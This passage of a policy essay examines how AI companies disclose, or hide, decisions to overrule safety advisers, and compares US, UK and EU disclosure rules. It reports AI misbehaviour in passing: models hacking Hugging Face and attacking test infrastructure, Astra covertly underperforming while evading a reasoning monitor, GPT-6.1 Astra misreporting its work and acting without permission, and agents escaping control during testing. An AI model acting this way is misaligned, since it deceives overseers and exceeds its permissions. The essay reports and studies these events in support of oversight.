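In March 2026, by contrast, OpenAI indefinitely postponed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) describes internal pushback over mental health, unacceptable error rates in age checks, and a warning from advisers that the feature could become a "suicide coach". It also mentions investors' worries and a change of business strategy. The advisers got the result they wanted, but it is hard to tell whether they persuaded anyone or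 whether OpenAI would have dropped the idea anyway for business reasons.

### Astra's slowdown and release

No OpenAI release decision is better documented in public than the one on Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. The article reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

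OpenAI's delay of its Astra model may have been the first time a frontier AI company publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes what the company paused. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured the training infrastructure. It then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back some of the larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra longer, including one it restarted on 28 August. By September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first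 announcement.

OpenAI at first limited the release's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. An advisory group might well recommend a compromise like this, but an executive might also choose it to get around a recommendation to wait.

Some of the published evidence supports the decision to launch. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never tried.

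Other results give reasons for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which testers told models including Sol and Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it from a monitor that reads their written reasoning. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra acts as an agent. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card's alignment section that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

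A careful adviser could have seen these results and asked for another month, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether one did. *Path to Astra* uses "we" throughout and names neither the SAG nor the SSC. The same is true of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published on the day of the release. The system card reports the Critical rating with the words "we determined". These documents don't confirm that OpenAI followed the decision process in its own framework, or show whether the SSC approved the launch, asked for changes or sent it back for more work. They provide much of the fourth level of disclosure, the evidence, about the model, but only the first level about who overruled whom.

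OpenAI has said even less about another model. It has deactivated an unreleased system that played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has not publicly named the system or said who decided to deactivate it.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the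 decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This looks like a success, because researchers found a problem and OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. Giving up the launch is also stronger evidence of restraint than delaying it would be, although OpenAI probably sacrificed less than it appears. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it already had a very strong model to sell, and it expected its next models to be even more capable.

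The reports don't identify who made the decision. Jain may have had the authority to make it herself. The SAG may have recommended dropping the model, and Altman may have agreed immediately. Or Altman may have wanted to launch and the SSC may have refused, which would make this the most important board override in the industry so far. Jain's explanation fits all three possibilities because she described what was wrong with the model, not how the company reached its decision.

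Jain gave the Journal an interview, so the story wasn't simply a leak. But OpenAI might not have announced the cancellation without the newspaper's interest, since customers don't usually notice when a model they have never heard of isn't released.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

When Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, it listed several ways in which it had fallen short of the first version, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed little risk, and from its description that seems right. The lapses were procedural, and the company did not describe anyone being overruled. Still, it is useful for a company to disclose that it broke its own rules, even when the breach is minor.

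Companies can also change a safety rule before they have to break it. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled back this commitment in February 2026, as Axios noted in its report on the Astra slowdown. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. This argument has some merit, but continuing to train in that situation would once have been a visible breach of policy, and Anthropic would no longer have to explain it as one. In August 2026, days before OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders cannot know whether all of Anthropic's safety staff agreed.

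Google's best-known lapse was the late publication of a model card, the company's equivalent of a system card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later. The delay does not show whether anyone disagreed over the release, but it left outsiders without the test results in the weeks when they were most useful.

The plainest allegation of an executive override concerns Meta. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a child safety lawsuit. As the state presents them, the messages show that staff pressed for parental controls over Meta's chatbot companions in early 2024 and learned that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had decided against them. Meta replied that the state had picked its evidence selectively. The dispute is about harm to minors, not the catastrophic risks in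 most safety frameworks. But if the state's account is accurate, outsiders have seen part of the advice, the decision and some of the correspondence in between, which is more than they have seen for any OpenAI model.

xAI, Musk's own AI company, came close to having its record examined at the OpenAI trial. Musk's testimony had raised the question of whether xAI's safety record was now fair game, but the lawyers could not go into the safety details of specific products, as Lopatto (2026) reported.

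### Why the known cases do not give a rate

The number of known cases does not show whether overrides are rare, because nobody knows what share of overrides become public. That share probably also varies by kind of override.

Suppose a company's executives overrule their safety advisers twenty times in two years, ten times to hold a model back and ten times to release one. The company announces eight of the cautious decisions because they reflect well on it. One of the risky decisions becomes public after a model harms someone. An outsider counting the public cases would find nine overrides, eight of them cautious, and would think well of the executives. That count would miss more than half of the overrides, and the executives would seem cautious only because of what the company chose to announce.

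Court cases can distort the picture in the opposite direction. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI insiders to attack Altman's credibility. They therefore had much more reason to bring out stories about an ill-informed board than to ask about launches that went smoothly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the scope further, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. As a result, the jury heard a lot about candour and rather little about any particular model.

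Outsiders can also look for breaches by comparing a launch with the company's published rules. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, another OpenAI model, and claimed that its release violated California's AI safety laws. This method can't detect an override that the rules permit.

The overlap between press reports and court evidence can't be used to estimate how many overrides have occurred, because the two sources are not independent. Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population from two independent lists. If both contain mostly the same members, there probably aren't many others. But the India test and Toner's account were both in the press before they came up in court, so lawyers could have learned of them from the coverage.

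Kolter's testimony gives the best evidence that a safety committee can intervene without the public knowing. On 11 May 2026, the public could not attribute any delays to the SSC, though there had been at least two, plus an unknown number of informal ones. An analyst who concluded from the public record that the committee never intervened would have been wrong and would have had no way to find out. The same caution applies to the other companies. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, but OpenAI has also had its former directors and the chair of its safety committee questioned under oath, so the number of known cases is a poor basis for ranking its conduct against that of Google DeepMind or xAI.

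The table sorts the main cases by the channel that brought them to the public.

| Channel | Main cases | Time from event to disclosure | Most that outsiders learnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | GPT-4o update; open-weight model; Astra's slowdown and release; Anthropic's late evaluations | Days or weeks at OpenAI; up to about a year at Anthropic | Level 3 for GPT-4o. For Astra, extensive evidence about the model but nothing on who advised what |
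| Court testimony | The SSC's two requests; ChatGPT's launch; the contention about GPT-4 Turbo | Unknown for the SSC; over three years for sworn testimony on ChatGPT | Level 2 for the SSC, without the names of the models |
| Press report or leak | GPT-4 in India; GPT-6.1 Astra; ChatGPT's erotic mode | About 18 months for India; unknown for GPT-6.1 Astra | Level 2 for India. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the faults in the model but not who decided |
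| Regulator or other public authority | Meta's chatbot companions; OpenAI's notice to the White House about Astra | About two years for Meta; the same day as OpenAI's own announcement for Astra | Level 3 and part of level 4 for Meta, if New Mexico's account is accurate |

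## Why do companies keep these decisions private?

OpenAI disclosed how poorly its monitor caught Astra's deliberate mistakes, but not whether its advisers wanted to release the model. The test result is surely more useful to an attacker, so fear of attackers can't fully explain why OpenAI withheld the advisers' view. Companies have other reasons for privacy, some of them good. Most of these reasons justify withholding the evidence behind a decision (the fourth level of disclosure), but few justify withholding the fact that one person or body overruled another (the second level).

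### What each reason protects

A test report or a safety recommendation can contain trade secrets, such as how a company trained a model or what it plans to sell next. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and that outsiders would need experts to interpret them. They suggest giving full audit reports to boards and executives, and publishing summaries or redacted versions. In the imagined release, trade secrecy would cover much of the evidence and perhaps part of the chief executive's reasons, such as the waiting customer's name. It would cover the override itself only if competitors didn't know the model existed, and then only until the company launched or abandoned it.

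Publishing some details would help attackers. If the imagined company announced on 1 March that its advisers had found the filter easy to trick, attackers would know to target it. This is a good reason to withhold the evidence and some of the reasoning, but only until engineers fix the filter. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, withholding the details until a fix is available.

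Legal privilege covers less than people tend to assume. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege protects what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo on the risks of launching early is therefore privileged, and a company may reasonably fear that publishing its reasons would expose related legal advice. But the fact that the chief executive rejected a recommendation is not privileged merely because a lawyer attended the meeting.

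Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to withhold even a one-line notice, since a claimant could use it to argue that the company knew of a danger. The fear is realistic. O'Brien mentions a wrongful-death suit that Californian parents brought against OpenAI after their teenage son's long interactions with ChatGPT. But it is a weak justification for secrecy, because the secrecy protects the company from people it may have harmed. A stronger argument is that a jury, knowing the outcome, might treat any overruled objection as proof of recklessness, and executives would then follow bad advice to protect themselves.

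Boards also treat their proceedings as confidential, which was Kolter's reason for not telling O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release. Directors need room to try out half-formed arguments and change their minds, so there is a case for keeping minutes and individual votes private. That reasoning doesn't apply to the outcome. Boards regularly announce that they have dismissed a chief executive or approved a merger without publishing the discussion.

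Protecting frank advice is a more serious reason, because a company that loses it may make worse decisions. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the British government's rules for handling public funds, an official who has lost an argument with a minister should explain the minister's decision if asked. This respects the minister's right to frank advice and protects "the quality of internal debate". At an AI company, the same concern would justify withholding drafts, names and the wording of a dissent. Whether it also justifies hiding the override depends on how advisers would react to a notice that it had happened.

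Finally, employees may have signed terms that stop them from talking. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the GPT-4 test in India, left without signing. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back the equity and released most former staff from the promise. Confidentiality terms can reasonably protect technical evidence, within the limits of whistleblower law, but a promise not to criticise protects only the company's reputation, which doesn't justify secrecy at any level. Both kinds of terms explain only why staff stay silent, since the company can always publish the information itself.

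### Why silence costs companies so little

If outsiders distrusted silence, a company with a good record would want to publish it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), modeled sellers who know the quality of their goods, can prove it for free and can't get away with lying. Buyers in these models treat silence as bad news, so every seller discloses except, perhaps, those with the worst goods.

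Suppose three AI companies have safety records that score 2, 5 and 8. Outsiders know the three scores but not which company has which, and they credit each silent company with the average score of the silent ones. If all three keep quiet, each gets credit for a 5. The company with the 8 can do better by publishing its record, so it does. The average of the other two is 3.5, so the company with the 5 now gains by publishing too. Outsiders can then work out that the last company's score is 2. Economists call this unravelling.

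Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling can stop early if disclosure harms the company that discloses. Suppose publishing loses a company 2 points, because competitors learn something useful or lawyers find material for a lawsuit. The company with the 8 still publishes, because it ends up with 6 instead of the 5 it would get if everyone stayed silent. The company with the 5 stays silent, because it would end up with 3 by publishing and gets 3.5 otherwise. The company with the 2 also gets 3.5, because the company with the 5 is silent too. If publishing lost a company 5 points, even the company with the 8 would stay silent.

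Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), found that companies may withhold information even when publishing is free, provided outsiders can't tell whether they have any to disclose. Suppose two companies score 2, two score 5 and two score 8, and only one company in each pair has a record it could publish. The companies with records publish them if they scored 5 or 8, but the one that scored 2 stays silent. Outsiders can't distinguish it from the three companies without records, which scored 2, 5 and 8. The four silent companies average 4.25, so outsiders rate the one hiding its record at more than twice its actual score.

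Overrides fit Dye's case well. Many launches presumably involve no override, so silence after a launch has an innocent explanation, and a company that did overrule its advisers can use that silence to hide it. A rule requiring every system card to state whether an override occurred would remove that explanation. A company could still falsely report that none occurred, but this would be riskier than silence because several of its own staff could recognise the lie.

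The theory fits less well in two respects. Grossman and Milgrom's sellers can prove what they disclose, but outsiders can't check a claim that no override took place unless someone independent sees the records. Everyone in the example also agrees that an 8 is better than a 2, but a record without overrides is ambiguous, because a chief executive who always follows advice might have excellent advisers or timid ones. The first company to publish an override notice could therefore look worse than a competitor that kept ten overrides private. This is a good reason to impose the duty on all frontier AI companies at the same time instead of waiting for volunteers.

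### Could a company safely publish a bare notice?

For each model, a bare notice would state only whether the advisory group reviewed it before the decision, who made the decision, and whether and in which direction the decision departed from the group's recommendation. The first fact is included to reveal cases where the group was bypassed. In the imagined release, the notice would state that the chief executive launched the model on 1 March although the advisory group had recommended a delay, but it would not mention the filter.

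An attacker who read such a notice would learn that somebody had found a weakness, and might search for longer. This adds some risk, but probably not much, because people try to trick every major model from the day it comes out. If the danger were unusually serious, the company could tell the board's safety committee and a regulator immediately and publish the notice after fixing the problem.

OpenAI has already disclosed more sensitive information than a bare notice would contain, such as its reasons for launching the GPT-4o update and the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kolter's testimony about the two delays was close to a bare notice, except that it came out in court.

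The larger cost would be lost business. A hospital choosing between two models might avoid the one that a company had released against its advisers' wishes. That is not a good reason to withhold the information, because the hospital would be acting on something accurate and relevant. The hospital would be misled only if it assumed every override was reckless, and the company could correct that by publishing its reasons. A duty to disclose at the second level might therefore lead companies to voluntarily disclose at the third, since an executive with a good explanation would no longer gain by hiding it.

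### Ministerial directions in Britain

The British government already publishes notices of overrides. Every department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who is personally responsible for its use of public money. The officer checks proposals against four standards: regularity (whether the department has legal authority to spend the money), propriety, value for money and feasibility.

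HM Treasury says that when a proposal fails one of them, the officer should first try to change it so that it passes. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a written direction and name the standard that the proposal fails. Once the minister gives the direction, the officer must carry it out "without further ado", though a direction can't make an unlawful act lawful. The officer then sends the request, the direction and any other relevant papers to two parliamentary committees, the head of the National Audit Office and a senior Treasury official. The officer also publishes the request and the direction unless the public interest requires secrecy.

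In terms of the four levels, the public learns that the minister overruled the official, which standard applied, and often some of the minister's reasons. Parliament can also see part of the evidence. The government's collection of *Ministerial Directions* dates the presumption of publication to 2011. Northern Ireland adopted a similar rule in April 2021, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Ministerial Directions*.

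Directions are rare. The Institute for Government (2021), a think tank, found an average of fewer than three a year over the decade, although there were 19 in 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic. It also says ministers who hear such a warning normally choose another option. They may do so partly to avoid signing a public order, although they may simply find the advice persuasive.

The Institute for Government says in *One direction*, a comment on a direction from the transport secretary, that ministers give most directions for entirely legitimate reasons and that directions make it clearer who is accountable. An AI company that routinely published notices might get the same benefit, as readers learned to see an override as a decision somebody has to defend and not as proof of misconduct.

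The British system has gaps that an AI rule would need to avoid, including slow publication. The Institute for Government pointed out that the government took 17 days to publish a 2015 ministerial direction about Kids Company, a charity that collapsed that August. A notice that took 17 days would have come too late to warn users about OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update.

When a member of Parliament asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it does not publish this information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026). This leaves another gap, because the public, like Dye, cannot tell whether there were no such directions or the government is withholding them. Parliament has more information, because the officer must still send it the papers and explain when publication is likely to become possible.

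The comparison with AI companies is weakest on the adviser's position. An accounting officer answers personally to Parliament, and a direction moves responsibility for the decision to the minister, so the officer has a strong motive to ask for one. OpenAI's SAG answers to the executives it advises, and no legislature questions its members about a launch they opposed. Ministers also spend public money, which gives the public a claim to an explanation. A private company could dispute that it owes the public one, but its critics would answer that people outside the company bear the risk of a catastrophic failure whether or not they paid for the product.

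### Departing auditors and directors in the United States

American securities law, enforced by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), makes companies disclose certain disagreements to investors. Public companies must report major events on Form 8-K, generally within four business days, as Mondaq's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* explains.

When a company changes the accounting firm that audits its financial statements, it must report whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. It must also disclose any disagreement from the past two financial years that was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in the audit report if it had been left unresolved. SEC staff say the period also includes the time up to the day the auditor leaves. The company must then show the auditor its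 account and ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with it. If the auditor refuses to write one, the company should report the refusal.

A second rule requires a company to describe the circumstances when a director resigns because of a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. Under a 2004 SEC rule, the company must also file any letter from the director about the departure, including one that disputes the company's version.

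The SEC (2007) charged Hewlett-Packard under this rule after Thomas Perkins, a director, resigned in 2006 over how the company was investigating leaks from its boardroom. Hewlett-Packard had reported the resignation but not the reason. The company had viewed the matter as a personal dispute between Perkins and the chairman, according to an SEC official quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007). Hewlett-Packard settled the charges, and SEC staff now cite the case as an example of a disagreement that companies must disclose. An AI company could similarly try to avoid disclosure by calling a safety objection a clash of personalities, or by recording a recommendation to wait as a "concern". A notice rule would therefore have to define a recommendation, and preferably let the SAG's chair decide whether the group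 had made one.

The right of reply is the best idea to borrow from Form 8-K. If a company had to show its notice to the SAG's chair and publish any disagreement the chair stated, executives would find it harder to describe an override as a consensus. Ministerial directions offer a milder version, since the official's request appears alongside the minister's answer.

But both American rules apply only when somebody leaves. A director who loses a vote on a launch and stays on the board triggers no report, and neither does an overruled safety adviser who resigns, because an adviser is neither a director nor the auditor. OpenAI was not yet listed in September 2026, and even after a share sale, the rule on directors might miss the people who matter most for safety. Kolter and Christiano are directors only of the Foundation, so if only the company's shares were publicly traded, the rule would apparently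 not cover their resignations.

Securities law also serves investors, who mainly need to know what might affect the value of their shares. They might not be interested in an override that endangered other people but was unlikely to cost the company money. The disclosure rules could also become narrower. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited proposals for cutting immaterial disclosures from that regulation, which includes the rule on auditor disagreements.

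### Would advisers soften their advice?

A mandatory notice could damage the advice it is meant to protect. If members of the imagined advisory group knew that recommending a delay would trigger a public notice whenever the chief executive disagreed, they might write "launch with closer monitoring" instead and share their real view privately. Or the chief executive might call the group's chair before the meeting to find out what the group would accept, so that the formal recommendation always matched the decision.

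The public would then see notices reporting no overrides. The company would be worse off, because its board would also be reading softened advice, and anyone investigating an accident would find no written warning. Advisers who depend on executives for reappointment would be under the most pressure to soften their advice, which makes this a particular worry at OpenAI.

One reply is that the notice could leave out advisers' names and wording, which would give them much less to fear than a notice that included their memo. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the recommendation would still trigger the notice, and the executives would still know who had made it.

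The company could also require the group to finalise its recommendation in writing, and send a copy to the board's safety committee, before the chief executive responds. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a similar rule. People could still negotiate beforehand, but without seeing the chief executive's answer, and a reviewer with access to staff could ask them whether the written advice matched what they had thought. HM Treasury closes a related loophole by requiring ministers to confirm spoken directions promptly in writing.

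Another reply is that a notice can make advisers bolder. An accounting officer who stays quiet about a wasteful project may have to defend it personally before Parliament, but asking for a direction makes the minister responsible. A SAG member might welcome similar protection. If a model later caused serious harm, a published notice would show that the group had recommended waiting, while a group that had softened its advice would share the blame. Executives might also take a recommendation more seriously if they had to sign their names to a decision to reject it.

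The British record gives this some support, since officials asked for 19 directions in a single year when they had cause to. But it doesn't show how many others softened their advice to avoid asking, because it counts only directions. American auditors have a similar incentive to settle disputes quietly, and they also want to keep their clients.

The objection is therefore a strong reason not to publish the advice itself, but a weaker reason not to disclose that an executive rejected it. It is weakest when a company releases a model against advice, because that is when the protection of disclosure is worth most to the adviser and the information matters most to everyone else. Companies could wait until an annual report to disclose cases where an executive was more cautious than the advisers, so that a chief executive could hold a model back for another month without embarrassing the advisers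 who had cleared it.

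## What does the law make companies disclose?

No law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union expressly requires a company to tell the public that an executive rejected safety advice or that a board stopped a release. The European rules come closest, because companies that follow them must explain to a regulator how they decided to go ahead with a model. The three American states instead require companies to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The public can therefore see an outline of who makes decisions (the first level of disclosure) and some of the evidence (the fourth), but cannot see whether anyone was overruled, or why.

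### What companies have to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The duties most relevant to overrides apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

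A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. One is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure staff carry out the framework.

Both clauses call for a description of a process. The company in the imagined release could satisfy them by writing that senior staff review the test results and the chief executive then decides. It might not even need to mention the chief executive, because the act does not expressly require a framework to identify the decision-maker, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't. California could still require more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the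 level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces at the start.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it launches a model, which can be part of the system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and other steps the company took to meet the requirements of its framework.

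For the 1 March launch, the biologists' findings and the weakness of the filter would probably belong in that summary. It is less clear whether the advisory group's recommendation to wait would belong there too. If the company's framework made the group responsible for judging the safeguards, its recommendation would look like the result of an assessment, and leaving it out could mislead readers. The company would reply that the group was giving advice about a launch date, and that the act does not mention recommendations, dissent or reasons for a decision. The company probably has the better argument. It could also avoid the problem by leaving the advisory group out of its framework.

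The clause on outside evaluators has a similar weakness. A company must disclose how involved they were, and it could comply by writing that a laboratory tested the filter for a week. If the laboratory recommended against launching, the company would not have to say so.

A board's decision to halt a release is even less likely to become public, because a company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model. If the board committee cancels the launch, the company doesn't have to publish a report. If the committee delays the launch by six weeks, the report is due six weeks later and need not mention the delay. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 without disclosing delays like the two Kolter described in court.

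The act also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Neither the doubts about GPT-4o's flattery nor the dispute over Meta's chatbot companions would have qualified.

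SB 53 makes it riskier to lie about an override. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the imagined company wrote that its advisory group had supported the launch, the state could seek a penalty. If the company left the group's view out, the state would have a much weaker case. The ban therefore does little to stop a company from staying silent about a bad record, though it makes a company with a good record easier to believe.

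Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The law does not list embarrassment, fear of lawsuits or the wish to protect frank advice as grounds for redaction. If California required the transparency report to include notice that an override had occurred, without further details, companies would have few grounds for redacting it.

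New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of California's publication duties. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's wording might support a demand for a fuller account of who decides.

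New York's act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require override notices without a new law, although a company might argue in court that such a rule went beyond the act.

Illinois passed its law last, and the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The publication clauses in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are close to California's, but summaries must also be machine-readable. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

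The Illinois audit could reveal some bypasses. The company has to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, and the report must explain any material deviation from the act's framework and reporting duties, along with the rationale. Those duties include following the company's own framework, so skipping a review that the framework requires could count as a deviation, but overruling the advisory group would not if the framework lets the chief executive do so.

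### What only governments learn

All three states also require large developers to send them confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If a board kept a model from customers but staff continued to use it, the state might read about the model's risks, though the summary would not have to mention the board's decision.

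Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. An override is not an incident under any of these laws. Most of the definition of an incident requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies, since it began in tests of hacking ability but the models went far beyond them.

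Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the states' public records laws. The state offices will publish annual reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but they must anonymise and aggregate the information about incidents. Even if a company told a state that an incident followed an override, readers of these reports could not tell which company it was.

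California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If this is accurate, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents the state knew of. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, so even the higher number may be incomplete (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

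The European Union asks for more information about the decision itself. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

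Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The report must justify accepting the model's risks and describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether people outside the company influenced the decision. It must also include any available reports from independent evaluators.

The imagined company would find it hard to describe its decision honestly without mentioning that its advisers had wanted to wait. But the Code doesn't specifically ask for rejected advice, so the company might list the meetings and leave out what the advisers recommended. The AI Office could then request more information. The company usually wouldn't have to report a halted release either, because the report is due when the company puts the model on the European market.

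The European public would learn much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

The table applies the same test to each set of rules.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
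| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Code binds signatories |
| What the public gets | Framework; transparency report for each launch | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
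| What only government gets | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework; model report, including how the company decided; incident reports |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, security, public safety, other laws | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
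| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Must the public learn that an executive rejected safety advice? | No express duty | No, unless the new office adds one | No express duty | No; the AI Office probably should |
| Must the public learn that a board halted a release? | No | No, unless the new office adds a duty | No | No |

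For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. A company that would gain more than $1 million from launching early might treat the Californian penalty as an ordinary expense, although it would also have to consider the publicity and the possibility of several violations.

### How a voluntary framework becomes enforceable

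SB 53 lets companies write their own rules but makes those rules binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. The company can change the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Whether a company breaks the law by bypassing or overruling its safety advisory group depends on its framework. If the framework requires the group to review every model, launching one without a review breaks the law. If the framework forbids launching a model against the group's advice, doing so also breaks the law. But if it leaves the final decision to the chief executive, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, the chief executive can overrule the group without violating the framework or the law.

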